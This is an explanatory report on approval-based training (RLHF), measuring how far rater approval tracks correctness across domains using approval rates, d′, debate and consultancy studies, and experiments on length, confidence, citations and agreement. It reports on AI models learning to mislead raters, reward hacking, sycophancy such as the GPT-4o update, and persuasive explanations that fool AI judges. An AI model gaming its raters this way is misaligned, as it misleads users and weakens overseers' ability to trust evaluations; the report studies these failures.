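# Persuasiveness and correctness of AI answers, compared by domain

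## How models are trained on approval

Approval-based training teaches an AI model to produce answers that people, or a stand-in for people, judge to be good. Its usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers apply it to large language models, which first learn to continue text by predicting the next word across a huge body of writing. A model at that stage holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a strong model with no further training continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to senators, executive orders and internet gambling law. After RLHF and related training, a model gives the name and the dates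 of the two terms, and stops.

For questions of fact, the method relies on the assumption that the answers people approve are mostly correct. That assumption fails to some degree in every subject, and probably more in some than in others. In this report, "the gap" is the extent to which approval fails to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

### The three steps of RLHF

The standard training method dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI introduced in 2022. Developers first continue training the language model on carefully chosen examples of questions with good answers, until it learns the question-and-answer format.

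The second step collects judgments. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater (the person or model whose judgment the developers record) picks the better one or gives each a rating. From many such judgments the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A common way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

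P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.5 gives 92%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The calculation uses only the text and the rater's choice, not whether either answer was correct.

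In the third step the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximize is, on average,

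r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how much the model's probabilities have shifted and β sets how heavily the shift counts. The smaller β is, the greater the optimization pressure, meaning the strength with which training pushes the model toward answers with higher reward. Developers need some such brake because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". Without one, training tends to find answers that score well for reasons nobody intended.

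### Correctness, approval and the predicted approval

"Reward" can mean several things, so what the proxy stands for can easily become unclear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities.

- Correctness is what the developers want. The best available record of it, the ground truth, often comes from several experts working without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to collect for every answer in training.
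- Approval is what a rater says about the answer, usually alone and in a hurry. Raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and tend to accept answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
- Predicted approval is the number that the reward model returns. Training uses it because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The reward model picks up the raters' weaknesses from their judgments and adds errors of its own.

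The more persuasive of two answers can be the wrong one, as in this invented example. A parent asks how much of a liquid medicine to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The label says 10 milligrams per kilogram, so the right dose is 200 milligrams. Answer A confidently gives a rate of 20 milligrams per kilogram, shows the multiplication to get 400 milligrams, and adds sensible advice about oral syringes and warning signs. Answer B is one clumsy line that gives 200 milligrams with no working.

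| | Answer A: 400 mg, explained well | Answer B: 200 mg, explained badly |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | No | Yes |
| Does a rater with three minutes and no label approve it? | Yes | No |
| Does a pharmacist who checks the label approve it? | No | Yes |
| Reward model's score | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The scores differ by 2.5, so the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the dangerous answer 92% of the time. If most of the raters who supplied its training data were like the hurried rater, that prediction may be quite accurate. The pharmacist's verdict does not change the prediction, because one pharmacist is a small part of the data. A third answer that gave 200 milligrams and explained it as well as answer A would score about the same as answer A. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward clear explanation but hardly at all toward the right number.

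Some answers exploit only the reward model. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarization system that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap, though people could barely read its summaries. Anyone who looks at such a summary rejects it, so the damage is limited. But a reward model's flaws come partly from the human raters, and an answer that exploits a shared flaw gets past both. The reward score and human approval then rise while correctness does not, and developers see what looks like progress. Wen and colleagues hypothesized that this happens in ordinary RLHF, then found it in an experiment with human evaluators.

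For some prompts, the distinction hardly arises. One of Lambert's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A warm reply and a blunt one can both give sound advice, so people's preference between them mostly settles which is better. Lambert describes this kind of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Approval is close to being the goal for such prompts, whereas on the dosage question it is evidence, sometimes poor, of whether the answer is correct.

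### Why the subject should matter

How poorly approval tracks correctness should depend on what a rater can do besides read the answer. A rater who doubts a sorting program can run it, and a wrong program will often fail visibly, however elegant its comments. Arithmetic can be checked with a calculator. No one, however, can rerun the interwar years to test whether the peace terms of 1919 made a second world war likely. A rater can check a date or a quotation, but the judgment depends on weighing causes, and historians who know the documents still disagree. The rater is left to judge the argument by its fluency, its coherence, and its fit with what they already believed, and a good argument for a wrong conclusion can have all of those qualities.

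Medicine and law fall somewhere in between. A question about dosage has a definite answer, printed on the label, but the rater may not have the label or think to check it. Approval therefore depends on whether the rater can find the correct answer in the time allowed, not on whether one exists. A rater who reads code without running it can't judge its correctness much better than a rater reading an answer about history can.

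This argument is a prediction, and it could be wrong for some domains. Wrong code can pass the few tests a rater writes, and a rater may know a lot about history.

### Annotators, users and automatic checks

Developers take reward from three main sources, which relate to correctness quite differently.

Approval data originally came from paid annotators, and developers still use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Annotators compare answers side by side, following written guidelines, and developers can in principle give them extra time, reference material or expert training. Their weakness, as in the dosage example, is that they often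 judge answers to questions they did not ask, on subjects they may not know.

Users know what they wanted, and their reactions are easy to collect, but those reactions may not show whether they got it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users can attach to the company's chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. The team added this reward to two others based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. They then compared three versions of the model in live use, with at least a million prompts each.

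| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The training did lead users to give more hearts. The replies became more cheerful, and the most heavily trained version sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not finished, because farewells had attracted hearts in the training data. That version's score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version. The Love reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factuality, because it mainly captures positive tone, which indicates little about whether a reply is true.

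OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT‑4o model made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

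The remaining source is an automatic check of correctness, which developers call a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests. No rater is involved, so a persuasive explanation does not raise the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that such checks are nearly free and return the same score every time, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the language model can exploit. It advises developers to "make the task verifiable if you possibly can". Every prompt in the reinforcement learning stage for Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, had a programmatic check, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not using RLHF.

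Most general-purpose models need both automatic checks and preference-based training, partly because a check rewards only the qualities it tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its model R1-Zero only on rule-based rewards. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the model wrote poorly and mixed languages. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek therefore began with automatic checks and added preference-based training at the end to fix the writing.

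By 2026 several developers had settled on scoring answers differently for different types of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a second model that verifies answers in science and mathematics. For tasks that can't be verified, StepFun used a reward model trained on preferences. It chose a model as the verifier in the sciences because this beat a simple answer-matching program by an average of 2% in its tests, so some "automatic checks" also depend on a model's judgment. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes removing questions that were not easily verifiable, including requests for general text, before training the model's reasoning. The reinforcement learning on reasoning then used only 3,995 problems, each paired with a way to verify the answer.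 A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

For tasks without an automatic check, models that grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, are replacing human raters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping the conventional reward model. Instead, the language model itself grades answers using rubrics, and the developers train its grading and answering together with only a small set of human annotations. Combining rubrics with automatic checks seems to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions did better together than either did alone.

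A rubric brings correctness into the reward only if its author wrote criteria that check for it. The criterion "States a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram" checks correctness, but "Explains the dose clearly" does not, and answer A would pass it. Even a factual criterion needs a grader that applies it properly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the grading model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to it during training. Training on a rubric grader's verdicts is still approval-based training, because the grader stands in for a rater.

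Developers increasingly use programs to check answers where they can, and rely on raters' approval for the rest. Approval is a reasonable target for tone and style. But it is also used for medical advice, legal analysis, explanations of past events and disputed political claims, where an answer can be plainly wrong and no program will detect the error. Raters also seem least able to detect errors in these subjects. In which domains, then, does approval match correctness closely enough to train on?

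## How the gap between convincing and correct is measured

To measure the gap, researchers need a set of answers, a rater's verdict on each, and a ground truth the rater has not seen. They compare how often the rater approves correct answers with how often the rater approves wrong ones. Approval is good evidence of correctness when the first rate is much higher than the second, but it is no evidence when the rates are equal, even if both are high.

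### Rates of approval and error

Let a1 be the share of correct answers that raters approve, and a0 the share of wrong answers they approve. Four common measures follow.

- The false-positive rate is a0.
- The false-negative rate is 1 − a1, the share of correct answers that raters reject.
- Pairwise accuracy applies when a rater sees one correct and one wrong answer to the same question and must choose between them. It is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the correct one, and guessing gives 50%.
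- The truth advantage is the extra success a persuader has when arguing for a true claim instead of a false one. In a consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it, this is a1 − a0.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false positives do more damage in training than false negatives, because false positives teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. This may understate the harm of false negatives. Training often works by comparing answers, so when a correct answer goes unrewarded and a wrong one is rewarded, training shifts the model toward the wrong one.

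### How often an approved answer is correct

A developer who trains on approved answers wants to know what share of them are correct. That depends on the two approval rates and on p, the share of all the answers that are correct:

P = p·a1 / (p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0)

Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model answers half of the questions correctly. Of 1,000 answers, 500 are correct, and raters approve 400 of them. They also approve 200 of the 500 wrong ones. So 400 of the 600 approved answers, or two thirds, are correct.

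If the same raters judge questions so hard that the model gets only one in ten right, they approve 80 of the 100 correct answers and 360 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 18% of the approved answers are correct. The raters are exactly as good as before, but there are far more wrong answers for them to approve.

Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a1/a0. That ratio is 2 here, so odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9. If raters approve 70% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the ratio falls to 1.14. With half of the answers correct, P is then 53%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from picking answers at random.

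### Discrimination and leniency

A rater can have a high false-positive rate either because they can't tell wrong answers from correct ones, or because they can but approve anything that isn't obviously bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that every answer leaves the rater with an impression of how likely it is to be correct, and that the rater approves the answer if the impression is above some threshold. Impressions vary, and in the standard version those from correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means leniency and a positive one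 means strictness. The formulas are

d′ = z(a1) − z(a0)

c = −½ [z(a1) + z(a0)]

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

| Invented rater | Approves correct | Approves wrong | d′ | c | P if half are correct | P if a tenth are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 67% | 18% |
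| Strict | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 | 75% | 25% |
| Easily misled | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | −0.68 | 53% | 11% |

The lenient and strict raters are equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The strict rater approves a smaller share of wrong answers among those they accept, but rejects twice as many correct ones. Asking the lenient rater to be more careful might make them rate like the strict one, but the easily misled rater would need better information or more skill.

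Pairwise comparison removes the effect of general leniency, because a rater who must choose one of two answers can't approve both. Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy depends only on d′ and equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2. That share is 78% for the lenient and strict raters and 59% for the easily misled one.

z is infinite when a rate is 0 or 100%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so a rater who approves 20 of 20 correct answers gets a rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people trying to spot AI teammates.

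Some researchers reverse the labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models as overseers of recommendations, counts rejecting an error as a "hit" and rejecting a correct recommendation as a "false alarm". It cites a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. An overseer with those rates approves 1% of wrong recommendations and 42% of correct ones, which in the terms used here gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of +1.3. It discriminates well but is extremely strict. Because an overseer that suspects everything will catch errors by accident, the study also records whether each rejection names the criterion that the recommendation violated.

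Discrimination can improve while leniency stays about the same. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), a training session raised analysts' discrimination (d′) by 0.36, with no significant change in leniency (c).

### How a plausible explanation changes a verdict

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found nearly the reverse in AI raters. They tested 14 models that can read images and text and that developers might use to judge other models' answers. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered each question once, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key,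 and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

The team then repeated the test with the same answers, adding an explanation of 80 to 100 words supporting each one. Some explanations were plain justifications, and some were the step-by-step reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer. Others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority.

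| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Change in c | | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| Change in d′ | | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

Each of the three kinds of explanation raised the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by about 13 points, from 58% to about 70%. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations mainly made them more lenient. The average changes in d′, which measures how well judges distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, were too small to distinguish from zero, although a modest gain or loss is possible. Discrimination was already poor without explanations,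 when the average rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5.

Most of this does not show up in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges' extra approvals of correct answers nearly made up for their extra approvals of wrong ones. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points. The distortion would be larger for a developer who used such judges to estimate a model's performance. About 47% of the answers were correct, but based on their average approval rates, the judges approved 67% of all answers when shown no explanations and 78% when shown plain justifications.

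Greater leniency would do no harm in pairwise training if it applied equally to both answers, but in the earlier dosage example, only the wrong answer came with an explanation. If an explanation raises a judge's impression of an answer by as much as the plain justifications lowered the threshold, a judge with a d′ of 0.5 would pick a correct answer without an explanation over a wrong answer with one about 53% of the time, compared with 64% if neither had an explanation. These percentages are calculated from the theory, and the study did not test them.

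Two control conditions suggest that the judges were responding to support for the specific answer and not just to the presence of text. Generic filler about "key visual elements" made them very slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, raising c by 0.95.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong ones. On 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers given without an explanation and 77% of those given with a persuasive one. The effect also varied between models. The eight open-source judges lost about 20 points on the main set, while two of the six proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present. Cai and colleagues ran the judges at the lowest reasoning setting,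 so the effect may differ in size for models that think for longer, or for people.

### A dispute over how to score judges

The choice of measure can also make one way of judging look better than another. Elasky and colleagues compared consultancy with debate, which adds a second model to criticize the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

They did not want to use accuracy, since consultancy pushes judges to agree. In one of their tests the judge approved every answer. Because 60.8% of the answers happened to be correct, its accuracy was 60.8%, although it had told nothing apart. They used macro-F1 instead, which scores the verdicts "correct" and "wrong" separately and averages the two scores. The F1 score for a verdict is

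F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the relevant answers that receive the verdict. For the judge that always agrees, the verdict "correct" has a precision of 0.608 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.756. The judge never gives the verdict "wrong", which therefore scores 0. The average is 0.378.

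In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same research, someone who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 has its own bias, favoring judges who give the two verdicts about equally often. If half of the answers are correct, a judge who approves at random half of the time scores 0.50, while one who approves at random 90% of the time scores 0.40. Judges could therefore score worse under consultancy than under debate merely because consultancy makes them approve more answers.

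The researchers accepted the point and checked it in two ways. First, they calculated the scores random judges would get at the same approval rates. On one set of programming problems, the judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 0.01, whereas the actual difference was 0.14.

They then used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

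J = a1 − a0

J is 0 for a judge who approves at random, however often, and 1 for a perfect judge. Measured by J, the difference between debate and consultancy remained significant in all five settings where macro-F1 had shown a benefit. That answers the objection about chance, but J still depends partly on how lenient the judge is. For example, a judge with a d′ of 1.09 has a J of 0.42 with a neutral threshold and 0.26 with a very lenient one (c = −1).

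Both approval rates for the programming problems can be calculated from the published figures. The judge approved about 95% of correct answers in either format, but 62% of wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. Its d′ was about 1.4 after consultancy and 2.1 after debate, so it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better after debate. The apparent size of the benefit depends on the measure. Accuracy was 7.6 points higher after debate, while balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, was 14.3 points higher.

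### Why figures from different domains are hard to compare

If the false-positive rate were 60% in an experiment on medicine and 30% in a separate experiment on mathematics, that would not show that medicine has the larger gap. The experiments probably differ in several ways besides domain, each of which can produce a difference that large.

**Time.** A time limit can matter more in one domain than in another. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges, allowing them either ten tokens (a few words) or up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Of the 13 judges tested both ways, 8 did better with ten tokens in mathematics, and 8 did better with reasoning on general questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B rose from 71% to 95% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

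The judges in that study were also given the correct answers. The best scored 92–97% in mathematics and 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but these figures mostly measure how well a model can match an answer to a key. High accuracy is also unimpressive when most of the answers being judged are correct. In one of the mathematics sets, the two models being judged solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89%.

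Measured accuracy depends partly on the rater. Elasky and colleagues had a small model judge programming answers with no arguments attached, and it scored a macro-F1 of 0.66. A larger model from the same family scored 0.80 on the same answers. Shortening the small model's instructions raised its score to 0.75 but lowered the score of a judge from another family. An experiment that used specialists in one domain and crowd workers in another could not separate the effect of the domain from that of the raters' expertise.

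**Difficulty.** The judges tested by Cai and colleagues rejected 84% of wrong answers on the easy questions and 42% on the main set. The difference may not be due to difficulty alone, because the wrong answers to the easy questions were deliberate and those in the main set were a model's real mistakes. Plain justifications reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 8 points for charts, 9 for medical images and 21 for the pictures chosen to cause false descriptions. This comparison of domains is fairer than most because the judges and the procedure were the same, but the three sets may not have been equally hard.

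In many debate experiments, researchers assign a model an answer to defend, sometimes one it would never have given. This lets them test the true and false sides of the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the truth advantage. But a model may argue poorly for an answer it would reject, and outside experiments, wrong answers are usually ones the model chose itself. Elasky and colleagues let their models choose. Wrong answers are then more common on hard questions, where a weaker judge is also likely to fail, and the share of correct answers varies with the task instead of staying at 50%.

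In studies of people taking advice, researchers also choose which cases to count. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how often people accept correct and incorrect AI advice using only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. This excludes every wrong AI answer that the person would have given anyway.

### Errors in the ground truth

All of these measures assume that the ground-truth labels are right. If a correct answer is labeled incorrect, a rater who approves it appears to have been fooled. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, but 5% of those, or 45 answers, are labeled incorrect. A perfect rater approves all 900, including 45 of the 145 answers labeled incorrect, and so has a measured false-positive rate of 31%. The problem grows as models improve, because real errors become rarer and mislabeled answers make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

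Elasky and colleagues discarded three sets of programming and mathematics problems (BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math) because the labels were too often wrong. An audit of BigCodeBench, done largely by AI models, flagged 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test accepted only a list one day shorter. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, the team had measured a false-positive rate of 90% for debate, compared with 30% when the judge saw only an answer. They later found that the difference arose because the faulty tests rejected correct code, not because critics had learned to deceive judges.

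Expert answer keys have errors too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answers were correct in all of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

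*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit, covering six sets of physics problems. In the three sets drawn from public sources, physicists examined 152 cases that the original grading had marked wrong and judged the model to be at fault in only four. Some of the rest had faulty questions or reference solutions. In others, the automatic grader had failed to recognize a correct answer in a different form, such as P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18. For these three sets, the auditors looked only at questions on which every attempt by one strong model had been marked wrong, so they would have missed most cases where a wrong answer was marked correct.

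Faulty labels are less of a problem for comparisons within an experiment. In a sample from Cai and colleagues' study, human reviewers judged 93% of the ground-truth labels to be correct. Errors in the rest distort the judges' error rates, but they can't easily account for the 13-point drop, because each judge saw the same answers with and without explanations.

Even an accurate answer key may test only part of what makes an answer correct. In trial debates on olympiad mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a solution that reached the right number, but neither the model nor its critic had justified a crucial step. The solution is correct according to the key, but a mathematician marking the proof would not accept it.

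In mathematics, code and physics, an auditor can show that an answer key is wrong by redoing the work. In history or law, the answer key is often the view of a few experts, and an auditor may have only another expert's opinion to check it against. So some of the measured gap in those subjects will reflect disagreement among experts.

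## What makes a wrong answer convincing

In Cai and colleagues' tests, a supporting explanation alone made model judges accept more wrong answers. Human raters also respond to an answer's length, tone and citations, and to whether it agrees with them. To show that such a feature misleads people, an experiment has to change the feature without changing whether the answer is correct. Otherwise, raters might prefer long answers because long answers are more often right. Many studies don't do this, so their results allow more than one explanation.

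### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the style of an explanation affects trust in an answer. They took questions that a language model had already answered and had the model explain each answer in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The shortest explanations, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence. Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, with one style per question, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Different participants saw the same answer in different styles, so its correctness can't explain why participants trusted one style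 more than another.

Participants trusted longer explanations more. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit none, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short explanations against bare answers. But the extra text did not help participants tell correct answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, participants had a 54% chance of trusting the correct one more with long explanations and a 57% chance with bare answers, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favors there being no difference. Explanations similarly made Cai and colleagues' model judges more lenient but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

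A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and this experiment does not separate their effects. Cai and colleagues' results with generic filler suggest that extra words alone add little persuasive force, at least for model judges.

The evidence on confident wording was even clearer. Each step up in stated confidence raised participants' trust, with Bayes factors above 100 in all three groups. Most participants had little other basis for judging the answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

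An earlier, less controlled experiment pointed the same way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowd workers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normally worded ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

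Each instruction produced a different text with its own errors, so the study did not hold correctness constant. The comparison with the researchers' own marking partly corrects for this, but only if they judged the assertive and cautious texts by the same standard. Steyvers and colleagues did hold the answers constant, and their results make it more likely that tone itself was responsible.

### Citations and formatting

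Much of the evidence on citations comes from votes by ordinary users. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. The team used more than 12,000 of these votes to estimate how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning, using a Bradley–Terry model with a term for each feature. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. In this model, an answer one unit longer on the study's normalized scale would win about 58% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, and an answer one unit higher in citations would win about 55%.

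The researchers then had an AI system read the cited web pages for about 800 conversations and label whether each page supported the claim it was cited for. Irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant association with votes. Users may have noticed some of these contradictions, or there may have been too few to measure an effect.

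Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They did not add or remove citations, and they did not record whether answers were correct. A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true, and an answer with many citations may have other merits. Still, the votes suggest that users either rarely opened the links or didn't mind what they found.

The study offers weak evidence that formatting may affect which answers people prefer. In 544 comparisons on a general chat site, users chose between versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. On requests to process a text, they tended to prefer the version without search, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). That version often used headings and lists, and the researchers thought presentation might have influenced the votes. They did not test this by varying the formatting, nor did they check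 whether the answers were correct.

### Fluency and a conversational manner

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page of research news from the university. The tie suggests that fluency made up for the errors. The chatbots differed in both fluency and correctness, so measuring how much fluency adds to a wrong answer would require comparing a fluent wrong answer with a curt wrong one.

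Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar ran a similar experiment on conversational style, which McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University article. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received incorrect information, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible in the conversational version, although those who clicked a button to check it trusted it less.

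Every answer was wrong, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in correctness. This also means the experiment can't show whether a chatty manner would have raised trust in correct answers just as much. The article gives no effect sizes. Sundar attributes the added trust to conversational replies seeming tailored to the person asking, which weakens the usual assumption that machines lack a human touch.

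In an online experiment on customer service, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025, *Can you imagine?*) found that invented answers lowered people's satisfaction with a chatbot, but less so when the chatbot seemed more human.

### Agreement with the reader

An answer can also win approval by confirming what the reader already thinks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' preferences. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model predicted from these labels which answer the crowd worker had preferred, and was right for 71% of the pairs it had not seen.

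Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped. A more direct test compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the truthful answer, but not reliably.

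That work did not establish how often the favored agreement was deserved, since the correct answer agrees with the user when the user says something true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) reexamined HH-RLHF along with two newer datasets, one of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and the other, Community Alignment, of judgments from annotators in five countries. They used a model to label whether each user's claim was valid and to score how far each answer agreed with it, on a scale from 0 to 6. On 299 examples checked by people, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human labelers 92% of the time.

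Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
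| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

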